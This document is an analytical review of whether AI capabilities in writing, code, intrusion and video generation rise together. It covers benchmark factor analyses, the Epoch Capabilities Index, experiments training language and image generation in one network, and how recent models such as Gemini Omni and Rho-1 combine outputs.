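| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 92.5% |
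| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 57% |

The formula works well for the first three periods but gives too low a figure for the last. For a given average correlation, the first component is smallest when all the correlations are equal, so the extra seven points mean that the correlations had become uneven. Scores on some benchmarks still moved together, while scores on others no longer did. Krakauer links this to the arrival of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. He suggests that these models made the ability to search deeply for a solution less correlated with the ability to recall a wide range of facts.

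Four models are far too few to support this. With two models, every correlation is 1 or −1, and with four, chance can produce almost any pattern. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of the seven models from the third period, the first component reached 64% one time in 20. With four models, it would reach 64% by chance much more often.

Krakauer also reports a variance of 1.88 for the second component of the last period, but it can't exceed 1.44, because the variances of four rescaled benchmarks must add up to 4 and the first component accounts for 2.56. The error probably comes from using a different divisor in part of the calculation. Correcting for that gives about 1.41, which is still above the common threshold of 1 for counting a component. Krakauer calls the second factor suggestive, because his significance test couldn't be run on four models and found no second factor in any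 larger group.

The drop from 92% to 80% between the second and third periods has better support. Krakauer found a similar drop on five benchmarks, from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. He attributes the drop to companies pursuing different designs after a time when they were all building larger versions of similar designs. These samples are small too. A single correlation of 0.90 measured on eight models, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.53 to 0.98.

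Saturation could also produce the drop. The average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the maximum score, the real differences between them shrink, and noise from things like badly written questions makes up more of what remains. Noise on one benchmark doesn't correlate with noise on another, so the general factor would weaken even if the models were no more specialised than before.

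Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs between skills is weaker still. After he removed the general factor from the five-benchmark scores, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He concludes that, apart from general ability, strength in one area, such as knowledge, comes at the expense of another, such as code. But removing the factor creates negative correlations by itself. It is much like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The remainders add up to zero, so if one is high, others must be low. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation has to be −1/(K−1) for K benchmarks, or −0.25 for five, which is almost exactly the −0.24 he found.

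### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turns the shared part of benchmark scores into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b(C_m − D_b)))

This is the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR fits to its time horizons. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score is 73% if a(C − D) is 1 and 88% if it is 2. With a steep slope, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so the benchmark saturates quickly.

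A computer program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that have never taken the same test can therefore get comparable numbers, as long as other models have taken both models' tests. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and its component benchmarks, but the lowest was 0.46, so one number describes some skills much better than others.

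According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks in September 2026. The four skills have very different shares of the list:

| Skill | Benchmarks in the index |
|---|---|
| Reports and other writing | GDPval, DeepResearchBench, Lech Mazur Writing |
| Code | SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE, Aider Polyglot, MirrorCode and several more |
| Intrusion | Cybench, ExploitBench |
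| Generated images or video | None |

The index also includes the Remote Labor Index, where some projects require animation or video. But that test gives a single score for whole projects and lets agents use outside tools, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a model has become better at video.

Both intrusion benchmarks in the index test parts of an attack. Cybench consists of 40 security puzzles, and Claude Mythos Preview was close to the maximum score by June 2026. ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in one component of web browsers. The index includes no cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to break into, so a model could go from failing every range to completing them all without directly changing its score.

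Epoch AI measures intrusion in more detail in a separate index of about 15 cyber benchmarks. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skill (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If Mythos Preview had a smaller lead over the trend on the general index, its intrusion skill must have grown faster than its other skills. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for software engineering and maths, so it could track coding and intrusion separately for the same models.

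Nobody can calculate such a correlation for video, because that requires models with scores on both video tests and tests of the other skills. Most language models can't generate video, and dedicated video models can't write reports or code. Even Google's Gemini Omni Flash outputs only video. The correlation between video and the other skills is therefore unknown, rather than zero as in the earlier example. Dedicated video models also don't qualify for the index, which requires scores on at least four benchmarks.

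An analyst could compare companies instead of models. Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, ByteDance and xAI all make both language and video models, so the analyst could check whether the company with the best language model also has the best video model. But five companies are a very small sample, and a high correlation might show only that rich companies can afford to do both well.

### No agreed unit of capability

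*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no good scale. Nobody can show that one point on a capability index is the same amount of improvement at the bottom as at the top, whereas one degree on a thermometer is the same amount of warming at any temperature.

In Epoch's index, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as much as going from 50% to 73%. This follows from the curve Epoch chose, and Lewis points out that other curves would fit the data about as well but weight gains differently. He accepts that this makes little difference to the overall picture. The models' index values have a correlation of about 0.97 with their plain rankings.

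A bigger problem is that researchers design new benchmarks with current models in mind. The index began to rise faster in mid-2024, around when the first reasoning models appeared. But many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning also appeared then, and their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. Part of the acceleration may therefore come from testing models on what they had just become good at. *General capability* describes this explanation as consistent with the data but far from conclusive.

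The same effect could make a specialist look like a generalist. If Epoch AI adds several hard coding benchmarks, a model especially strong at coding will score higher on the index even if its reports are no better. The mix of benchmarks is changing fast. Burnham described an index of 39 benchmarks in late 2025, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven additions in one week of July.

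Lewis's argument weakens claims about the speed of progress more than claims that skills rise together. A rank correlation needs no unit, because it compares only the order of the models on two tests. In the discussion under his essay, Lewis agrees that the positive correlations give some support to the idea that some models are more capable in general. His point about the choice of benchmarks still applies, since a general factor drawn mostly from coding and maths tests will mostly reflect coding and maths.

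He adds that an index like Epoch's works because language models resemble each other, just as human intelligence tests work because human brains do. If people took the AI benchmarks, or AI models took the human tests, the general factor would be much weaker. A video model differs greatly from a language model, so there's little reason to expect one scale to suit both.

Some researchers have built a four-axis version of Epoch's index, which rates each model separately on abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent work and older question-answering tests. It predicts missing scores better than a single axis does. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions. One was that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. That assumption already favours the conclusion that skills rise together, so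 the result is poor evidence on whether they do. None of the four axes measures the ability to make images or video.

The ADeLe Team defines 18 abilities in advance rather than extracting factors. These include attention and several kinds of knowledge and reasoning. The team rates how much of each ability a task demands, then uses a model's results on the rated tasks to build a profile of its abilities. The profile is used to predict whether the model will succeed on unfamiliar tasks. Given one task that a model solves and one that it fails, the method assigns the solved task a higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The first version covers only language models and dates from March 2025, before most of the systems that can complete a simulated network attack.

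For some purposes, a profile or a list of milestones may be more useful than any index. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* recommends tracking milestones directly and putting sample outputs side by side. A reader can see that one video is better than another without knowing by how many points. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* accepts that an acceleration in its index would be easier to interpret if the index were more clearly linked to real-world effects.

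### Why the scores are correlated

Models improve over time at almost everything, and this alone can produce a high correlation between skills. Suppose coding and writing scores are unrelated within each generation of models, but the new generation's average is higher on both by three times the typical spread within a generation. With equal numbers of old and new models, the correlation across all of them is 0.69, about the same as Epoch AI's median correlation between categories. Epoch gives the same warning about its own figures, because some of its benchmarks include models released years apart, which rank in a similar order on almost any test.

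Krakauer tried to remove this effect by subtracting the average improvement over time from each benchmark. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in individual scores, so this was a large correction. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77% on five benchmarks and from 93% to 81% on four, but all the correlations remained positive. Models that were above average for their release date at one kind of task therefore tended to be above average at the others too, which general progress over time can't explain.

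Model size might explain this pattern, since companies release large and small models at the same time. Kearns (2025) argues in his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for the number of weights. Construct validity means that a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Using results from a public leaderboard, he built a statistical model in which size affects several separate abilities, which, together with measurement error, determine the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and his model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an earlier method that measured ability by principal components of the scores.

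His data come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of short reasoning tasks, so they cover a much narrower range than reports, code and intrusion. The correlations are also still real if his finding is right. If larger models are better at everything, a company that builds one can expect gains in every skill it measures. But the correlation would then not be evidence that learning to code makes a model better at writing, because size would be improving both.

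Scores may also rise together because the tests overlap. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can arise without any single underlying ability, if each test draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them. For example, coding and breaking into networks both require reading unfamiliar software, and coding and report writing both require following long instructions. A model that improved at these smaller skills would improve at all three jobs. Generating lifelike video frames probably shares fewer skills with them, although planning a film from a script might share more.

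Companies may also train for each skill separately. They know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make its index overestimate some models. If a company buys training data for coding, maths and office work in the same year, its models will improve at all three, even if training in one skill doesn't improve the others.

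Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only raise all the skills together. In the "contingent" one, skills are independent, and developers have to improve each one separately. He takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths. But the component was barely significant, and a mixture of the two worlds would fit the data equally well.

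The difference matters a lot for video. In the deep world, a company that improved its language model could expect some benefit when it taught the same network to make video. In the contingent world, it would have to pay for all the video training and might prefer to keep a separate model. Burnham notes that benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what a model trains on and measure how its other skills change.

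## Training experiments with language and image generation in one network

To find out whether one skill helps another, researchers can train two networks identically, except that one also learns to generate images, and then compare their language ability. Several teams published such experiments in 2026, mostly with small networks and still images.

### Three ways to combine language and images

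One approach turns everything into tokens. A helper program replaces the patches of a picture with codes from a fixed list, the network learns to predict the codes much as it predicts words, and another program turns the predicted codes back into a picture. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model of this kind with about a trillion weights that interprets and generates text, images, video and audio. It generates video frame by frame, filling in each frame from coarse to fine. Short codes lose detail, so ERNIE uses richer, uncompressed data to interpret a picture and needs the codes only to generate one.

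Another approach keeps images as continuous numbers and generates them by flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method that most video models use. During training, a program mixes each image with random noise:

mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × image

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean image). The network receives the mixture and has to predict the direction from the noise to the image, which is image − noise. Suppose one number in the image is 3 and the matching noise is −1. At t = 0.25 the mixture is 0, and the correct direction is 4. Following that direction for the remaining three quarters of the way adds 0.75 × 4 = 3, which recovers the image's value of 3. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and takes a series of small steps, often 25, in the directions it predicts.

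The same network predicts text one token at a time, so it makes two kinds of error. The training program adds them together:

total loss = 1.0 × language loss + 3.0 × image loss

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), at Meta and New York University, used these multipliers on the language and image losses in *Beyond Language Modeling*. The multipliers determine which skill training favours when improving one worsens the other. Suppose a change to the network would lower the language loss by 0.02 and raise the image loss by 0.01. With equal multipliers, the total loss would fall, so training would favour the change. If the image loss were multiplied by 3 and the language loss by 1, the total would rise and training would steer the network away from the change.

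A developer can also join two finished models. *UniVideo* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) connects Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which interprets images and video but outputs only text, to the video generator HunyuanVideo-13B. A small network called a connector converts the language model's internal numbers into a form the generator can use. The researchers trained the connector and the generator but kept the language model's weights fixed.

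Because Qwen is frozen, learning to make video can neither harm nor improve its language ability, and the understanding scores that Wei and colleagues report for UniVideo are Qwen's own. On VBench, an automatic video test, UniVideo scored 82.58, slightly below the original HunyuanVideo's 83.24. Wei and colleagues call UniVideo an "assembled" system rather than one trained end to end. Its parts are more tightly connected than those of an ordinary pipeline, because the generator receives more than a written instruction. But only networks that learn both skills in the same weights can show whether the skills help each other.

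### Which skills help which

These experiments usually measure language ability by perplexity. A network reads a text it hasn't seen before and gives a probability, p, to each token that actually comes next. Over n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p)

If the network gives every correct token a probability of 1/16, its perplexity is 16, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction, which is only a rough guide to whether a model could write a good report.

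*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), an August study from Meta and the University of Oxford, tested each direction of influence between kinds of data separately, holding one kind at 50 billion tokens and adding up to 200 billion tokens of another. Adding text to a fixed amount of image data made the networks better at answering questions about pictures and generating them. The image loss fell even when the networks generated pictures without a text prompt, so better reading of prompts can't fully explain the improvement.

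Training on images did little to improve language. When the researchers added image generation to a fixed amount of text, language scores rose and fell slightly with no trend. Adding images with captions for the networks to predict made language slightly worse, which the researchers attribute mainly to captions being unlike ordinary writing. Developers therefore have a good reason to include text when training a video model, but no comparable reason to include images when they want better reports.

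The team also used artificial scenes of coloured shapes to see what kind of knowledge carries over. In one test, the networks learned to describe yellow objects but never to draw them. They then drew yellow no better than networks that had never been shown the colour. Knowledge of size, number and position partly carried over from describing to drawing. Drawing gave almost no immediate help with describing, but networks that had drawn a colour or shape later learned to recognise it faster. Standard tests would not detect this benefit because they don't measure how quickly a network learns something new.

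Tong and colleagues found a larger benefit from video. They trained one network on 100 billion tokens of questions about images. Other networks each got 20 billion tokens of these questions plus 80 billion of plain text, captioned images or unlabelled video, and all of them answered better than the first. The experiment tested visual questions, so it doesn't show whether video improves writing or code.

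### Competition for capacity

A network has a limited number of weights, so two difficult skills may compete for them. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested this by training networks on 50 billion text tokens and 50 billion image tokens, varying how complicated the images were. The table compares the resulting perplexity with that of a network trained only on the text.

| Images | Change in text perplexity |
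|---|---|
| Plain coloured backgrounds | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video frames | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

The researchers conclude that simple images help language, while complicated ones use up capacity that language needs. But the harm is very small. In their longer runs, models that differed by 0.5 in perplexity also differed by about 1.5 percentage points on a set of 11 language tests. At that rate, photographs would lower scores by about 0.2 points.

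The increases may be noise. The team used only one random seed, so the study doesn't show how much perplexity varies between otherwise identical runs. In another experiment, text always made up half the data, and only the balance between interpreting and generating images changed. Perplexity still ranged from 15.98 to 16.06 with no clear pattern, a spread about as large as the supposed harm from photographs. The gain from plain backgrounds is harder to dismiss as noise, but it's strange enough that another team should repeat the experiment.

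Tong and colleagues had reported a different result for video in March. They trained networks on 520 billion tokens of text and 520 billion of images or video, and the one that learned from raw video had a slightly lower perplexity than the text-only network. The one that learned from web images with captions did worst, and they suspected that the captions were more to blame than the pictures. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, all the combined networks did slightly worse than the text-only one. The March and August studies share a researcher and much of their method, so they are not fully independent.

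How the network shares its weights seems to matter more than the choice of images. In a transformer, the design behind almost all language models, attention layers let each token draw on other tokens, and feed-forward layers then process each token on its own. The August study gave text and images separate copies of some of these parts:

| Parts that text and images have separately | Change in text perplexity | Change in image loss |
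|---|---|---|
| None | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Feed-forward layers | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Feed-forward layers and attention | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| Feed-forward layers, attention and final normalisation | About 0 | About 0 |

Giving text and images separate feed-forward layers turned a loss into a gain, but also separating the attention layers removed most of that gain. A plausible explanation is that attention passes information between text and images, while the feed-forward layers store what is specific to each. However, the researchers ran this test with plain backgrounds and nonsense text, which they chose because these had shown the largest benefits.

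Tong and colleagues got a similar result from more realistic data. Separate feed-forward layers lowered the model's perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13 and slightly improved the images. The separate layers don't add computation for each token, but they increase the number of weights from 1.5 billion to 2.3 billion. Some of the improvement may simply come from having more weights.

The last row of the table also shows a problem with the strict reading of "one system" as one set of weights. A network that keeps all these parts separate is practically two networks stored in one file. It would pass the strict test even though training on text adds almost nothing to its skill with images, and vice versa. When the test is used to look for converging skills, it should therefore be combined with a measure of how many weights the skills share.

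### Runs with 13.5 billion weights

The August study then trained larger networks on two trillion tokens. These used a mixture of experts, a design that replaces each large feed-forward layer with many small ones, called experts. The network uses 16 of 256 experts for each token, so only 1.5 billion of its 13.5 billion weights are active at a time. The one network in the table without experts has 3.5 billion weights.

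| Run | Text / interpreting images / generating images | Perplexity | Language accuracy | Score on image questions | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly text | 70 / 25 / 5% | 11.67 | 54.3% | 43.1 | 0.482 |
| Balanced | 50 / 25 / 25% | 11.97 | 52.9% | 41.4 | 0.467 |
| Balanced, images introduced late | 50 / 25 / 25% | 12.25 | 51.8% | 40.7 | 0.471 |
| Balanced, no experts | 50 / 25 / 25% | 12.14 | 52.0% | 40.5 | 0.459 |

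As expected, the mostly-text network did better at language. It also scored highest on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain what the prompt describes, despite training on only a fifth as much image generation as the others. Its image loss was slightly worse, at 0.272 against 0.261 for the balanced network, so the extra image data did help by that measure. Still, a language developer could apparently add fairly good image generation by using about 5% of the training tokens for it.

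The table has no text-only network for comparison, so it doesn't show whether adding images makes a network worse at language. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* measured that effect only in smaller networks.

The network trained only on text for the first 60% of training, and on images after that, was worse at both language and questions about images than the balanced one. The researchers also trained a series of smaller networks, starting image training later in each one, and image skills declined steadily. The networks that started later relied less on the picture and more on the surrounding text. Most combined models are built from a finished language model, which is cheaper than starting again, so their visual skills may be weaker as a result.

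### Separation by task

Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, started from an already trained language model, Qwen3-1.7B. They taught it to generate images and answer questions about them, and compared three designs. With full sharing, the same layers process everything. With a separate visual branch, the language model handles text, and new layers that start untrained handle all images. With a task-specific split, the language model handles text and the images to be interpreted, and the new layers handle only the images to be generated.

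In the table, "two models" means one copy learned only to interpret images and another only to generate them, while "joint" means one network learned both. GenEval2 is a newer version of GenEval, and HPSv3 estimates how much people would like a picture. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Design | Training | Reading text in images | Visual and spatial questions | GenEval2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
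| Full sharing | Two models | 71.96 | 60.72 | 51.16 | 7.05 |
| Full sharing | Joint | 72.12 | 61.77 | 51.03 | 5.92 |
| Separate visual branch | Two models | 66.84 | 59.54 | 57.55 | 7.72 |
| Separate visual branch | Joint | 62.11 | 57.49 | 63.47 | 7.97 |
| Task-specific split | Joint | 72.09 | 62.38 | 63.96 | 7.90 |

With full sharing, joint training slightly improved understanding but made the pictures less appealing, though they matched their prompts about as well as before. With a separate visual branch, generation improved but understanding got worse, including a drop of almost five points in reading text. The task-specific split came close to the best score on every measure.

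This comparison isn't entirely fair to the other designs, because Wu and colleagues gave the task-specific network extra practice at reconstructing partly hidden images. They also didn't train a pair of single-skill models with the task-specific split, so it's unclear whether joint training helped that design or just didn't harm it. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the two skills must conflict.

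This result doesn't necessarily contradict the August study, where giving text and images separate feed-forward layers worked well, because that study trained the whole network from scratch. Wu and colleagues' visual branch started from scratch alongside a language model that was already trained. Their separate branch also cut images off from what the language model already knew, which probably matters most for reading text in a picture.

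Joint training helped more when the two tasks needed the same knowledge. On Geometry3K, a test of geometry problems, the score rose from 59.90 to 65.39 when the network also learned to draw and edit diagrams. To check whether drawing itself was responsible, the team trained the network to describe the same diagrams instead, and the score reached 63.56. About two thirds of the gain therefore did not require drawing. On another geometry test, training on descriptions worked slightly better than training on drawing.

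The closest thing to a coding test used Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG), a format that stores a picture as written drawing commands. One task was to write the SVG code for an icon, given its image, and the other was to generate the icon from the code. Learning both tasks raised the score for writing code from 80.64 to 81.70 and the score for generating icons from 80.21 to 86.52. Here too, image generation improved far more than writing. Writing a few lines of drawing commands is also much simpler than repairing a large program.

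### One network against a pipeline

Sharing weights could also help when a model is used. Wu and colleagues tested this on image edits that require some reasoning, such as showing how a scene will look after some event. They compared a two-model pipeline with a single end-to-end model. In the pipeline, one model studied the picture and the request and wrote an explicit instruction, which the second model carried out. The end-to-end model did all of this itself. The models started from the same weights and learned from the same examples.

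On RISEBench, the end-to-end model scored 18.88% and the pipeline scored 16.66%. That is 68 successes against 60 out of 360, a gap that chance could easily produce, and the pipeline did better on the logic problems. On KRIS-Bench, the end-to-end model scored 68.33 and the pipeline scored 66.48. This is better evidence because the end-to-end model led in all three categories, though by small margins.

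The advantage probably arises because a written instruction leaves things out. The pipeline's second model received the picture and the original request but not the first model's reasoning. The water-bills pipeline had the same weakness.

A matched comparison is the right way to isolate the effect of the design, but customers can pair the best available language model with the best image or video model, and that could easily outweigh a two-point advantage. The experiment also covers only single edits. In a project with dozens of clips, a pipeline lets the developer replace or repeat one stage without changing the others.

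### Larger models and real video

All the controlled experiments used small networks by current standards, and most of their visual data was images. The August study used eight frames from each video clip, and Tong and colleagues used one frame per second at low resolution. None of the experiments tested software engineering or network intrusion. The August study tested language with multiple-choice and short-answer questions, which could have missed a loss of skill at long coding tasks.

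Some evidence suggests that visual skills extend from images to video. UniVideo learned free-form editing only from still images but could apply it to video, for example by changing the material an object was made of. In *Context Unrolling in Omni Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one network to produce text, images, video and 3D geometry. The network scored 83.35 on VBench, just below the dedicated video models Wan2.1 (83.69) and HunyuanVideo (83.43). It was better than both at showing what the prompt described but worse on visual quality. It makes clips of up to 12 seconds at 480 × 640 pixels, which the researchers describe as far behind the best dedicated models.

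Yang and colleagues also compared their network's understanding of images and video with that of Qwen3-VL, which was built from the same language model but generates only text. Their network scored higher on 7 of 15 tests and lower on 8, including both video tests. Learning to generate images could have caused the lower scores, but the two models had different training data, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

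On an optimistic reading, the harm to language is close to zero, separate feed-forward layers or experts remove most of the conflict, and image generation needs only a small share of the data, so keeping the skills apart is only a matter of engineering. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 suggests that the approach at least works on a large scale. Before its final stages of training, it beat two strong open models, from DeepSeek and Moonshot, on most language tests, including four of five coding tests. The finished model scored 76.2 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, below GPT-5 at 81.7 and Gemini 3 Pro at 86.3. But Baidu doesn't report a matching model trained without images, video and audio, so neither result shows how those skills affected ERNIE's language.

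A sceptic would expect the competition to return in frontier models. They have far more capacity, but their developers also train them on much harder material. Lifelike video adds motion and sound to everything a still image contains, and in the August study the more complicated images seemed to do the harm. Tong and colleagues also found that language benefits more from extra weights and vision more from extra data, so the best design for one may become less suitable for the other as models grow. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* accepts that the balance could shift at that scale, but speculates that the shift could be for the better, with very large models using image generation to help them reason about the physical world.

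The results fit the optimistic view better, but they cover only small networks and simple language tests. Even if that view holds for larger networks, adding images still takes training time. When the August study kept the total at one trillion tokens and cut the share of text from 90% to 50%, language accuracy fell from 48.1% to 46.6%. A company that earns most of its money from code might train on more code instead of images and leave video to a separate model.

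## What developers have combined and what they have kept apart

AI companies rarely publish controlled experiments on their largest models, so their releases are the main evidence of which abilities those models combine. When a company chooses to sell separate models for reports and video, the reason may be technical, but it may also be cost, safety or what customers will pay for.

### What each model can output

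The table shows what each model can output without calling another model. A "cyber test" is any published result on breaking into networks or finding and exploiting software flaws.

| Model | Text and code | Images | Video | Published cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
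| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | No | Planned | Yes | Not applicable |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Rho-1 (Reka) | Text, code not demonstrated | Yes | Yes | None known |

No model has a yes in every column. The models with cyber results seem to output only text, and the two that output text, images and video have no known cyber results.

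OpenAI's page for developers lists text as GPT-6 Astra's only output. The model accepts images but not audio or video, and it can supply a picture only by calling an image generator as a tool. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better slides, spreadsheets, documents and code. A model can write all of these as text, so GPT-6.2 Astra probably outputs only text too. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's system card, which rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyber. According to the post, AISI placed the model at the frontier, but Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

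Google unveiled Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026. ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Its Latest Powerful And Cybersecurity-Focused AI Model* (2026) reports that Carbon understands images and other data better than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) says it can produce spreadsheets, presentations and reports. Carbon probably doesn't generate video, because Google sells video generation under another name, Gemini Omni.

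Meta's Muse Wonder Full, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro compete with these models on text and code. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that they score 50, 34 and 46 respectively, and Carbon 59, on an Artificial Analysis index that includes coding by agents. xAI also offers a video generator, Grok Imagine, but has not disclosed its design.

### One model, several names

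A model's name is a poor guide to its weights. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* announced that the company had built an image generator into GPT-4o, its main model at the time. OpenAI said it had long believed that generating images should be a primary capability of its language models. One of the sample pictures showed a whiteboard with the technical idea behind this:

p(text, pixels, sound)

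This is the probability of a piece of text, a picture and a sound occurring together. A network that learns this probability can use what it has learned about any of the three to predict the others. For example, a network trained on text about Newton's prism experiment could draw the experiment without a detailed description. The whiteboard listed world knowledge and better lettering in pictures among the advantages.

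A month later, OpenAI offered the generator to developers as a separate model called GPT-Image-1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds ChatGPT image model "GPT-Image-1" to API for developers*. Its successor, GPT-Image-2, also has its own entry in OpenAI's catalogue. OpenAI had described the first of these generators as part of GPT-4o, so the separate entries don't show that it has always kept images and language apart.

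One name can also cover several models. OpenAI called GPT-5 a "unified system" when it released it in August 2025, but the *GPT-5 System Card* describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each request. OpenAI planned to combine the models into one "in the near future". A year later, *Models*, OpenAI's catalogue for developers, still listed a separate "Instant" model for ChatGPT.

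### Specialist text models are disappearing

The same August 2026 catalogue shows that OpenAI has stopped making separate models for some kinds of text work. OpenAI sold a coding version, called Codex, of every main model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3. The catalogue lists no Codex version of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6, and OpenAI recommends the general GPT-5.6 Sol for coding.

OpenAI also used to have separate models for researching long reports and for operating a computer. The catalogue has no new versions of these either. OpenAI now recommends GPT-6 Astra for coding, research, computer use and document creation, but it has continued to release new specialist models for images, speech and cybersecurity.

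This fits the benchmark evidence that one text model can write both good reports and good code. It doesn't prove that combining the two improved either, because OpenAI might accept slightly worse code to avoid the cost of maintaining a separate coding model.

### Gemini Omni

Google has gone further towards combining language and video. In May 2026, *Introducing Gemini Omni* presented a model that could eventually "create anything from any input", starting with video. Google promised to add image and audio output later, but it kept Omni separate from the Gemini models it sells for agents and coding.

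The newest version, Omni 1.2 Flash, came out on 5 November. According to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026), it was the first Omni model that Google made generally available. It makes clips of 3 to 15 seconds, while the limit in version 1.1, released in late August, was 10 seconds. High-definition (720p) video costs $0.07 per second, down from about $0.10.

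At that price, the one-minute video about water bills would cost $4.20 if every first attempt were usable. It would take four clips instead of the six needed at the old limit, with fewer joins where a face or a street could change. Infobae's *Qué ofrece Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash para la creación de clips* (2026) explains that users can make a cheap draft, correct one detail without regenerating the whole clip, and raise the resolution only when they are satisfied.

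Longer clips aren't necessarily a sign of a more capable model. A company may limit clips to 10 seconds because longer ones use too much computing power, then raise the limit when it has more chips or a more efficient program.

It isn't clear how much of Gemini is in Omni. Google says that it built Gemini to handle several modalities from the start, and describes Omni as the point where Gemini's reasoning "meets the ability to create". That description and the wording of the model card, which also mentions Google's generative media models, fit at least three designs:

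- One network learned both language and video, and Google lets customers use only the video output.
- Google copied a Gemini model's weights and trained the copy to make video, so the two models started out the same but have since diverged.
- Google connected a Gemini model to a separate video generator, much as the UniVideo researchers connected Qwen to HunyuanVideo.

Google could make the first design one system in the strict sense just by letting customers use its text output. In the second design, the copy might have lost some of its language skill while learning video. The third design would be two networks, even if they were closely connected.

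The release dates are weak evidence for the second and third designs. Google released both Argon and Carbon in the roughly ten weeks between Omni 1.1 and 1.2. If the Omni and Gemini models were the same network, Google would probably update them together. But companies can also choose version numbers and release dates for marketing reasons.

Omni's lead on *Sci-VBench*, the test of scientific knowledge in video, also doesn't show which of the three designs Omni uses, because Gemini's knowledge could reach the video through any of them.

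### Rho-1

Reka, a small AI company, has been more open about its model's design. Reka's *Rho-1* (October 2026) describes a network with 19 billion weights that interprets and generates text, images and video, and can also output actions for a robot. Reka trained the network from scratch and released it as a research preview.

Reka published a session of five requests to show how this works. In it, Rho-1 draws a lighthouse, puts a box around it, turns the picture into a short video, changes the weather in the video to a snowstorm, and describes the difference between the two clips. The model writes text one token at a time and makes pictures and video by removing noise in eight passes. Everything it has read or made stays in one context, so the snowstorm request can refer to the earlier clip without describing it again. According to Reka, the session used no tools and no second model.

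Reka argues that this avoids two weaknesses of pipelines: each handover between models takes time, and each specialist model receives only a narrow request. A network like Rho-1 could keep the city's billing data in its context while generating the frames of the water-bills video.

But Rho-1 may share fewer weights than "a single neural network" suggests. Reka's diagram shows one stream of layers for understanding and another for generation, joined by shared attention. If each stream has its own weights, the design resembles the split between interpreting and generating images that worked best in Wu and colleagues' experiments. It would still be one trained system, with one part specialised for understanding and another for generation.

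The demonstration also doesn't test all four skills. None of the five requests is for a long report or a computer program, and the text answer at the end is only two sentences long. Rho-1's written reasoning before that answer wrongly describes snow falling in the sunny clip, although the final answer gets this right. Reka chose the session, so independent tests would be needed to show how often Rho-1 works this well.

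Rho-1 therefore shows that one fairly small network can write short texts and make video. The much larger ERNIE 5.0 is better evidence that a single network can also code well. Neither shows that a combined model can match the best specialists at everything.
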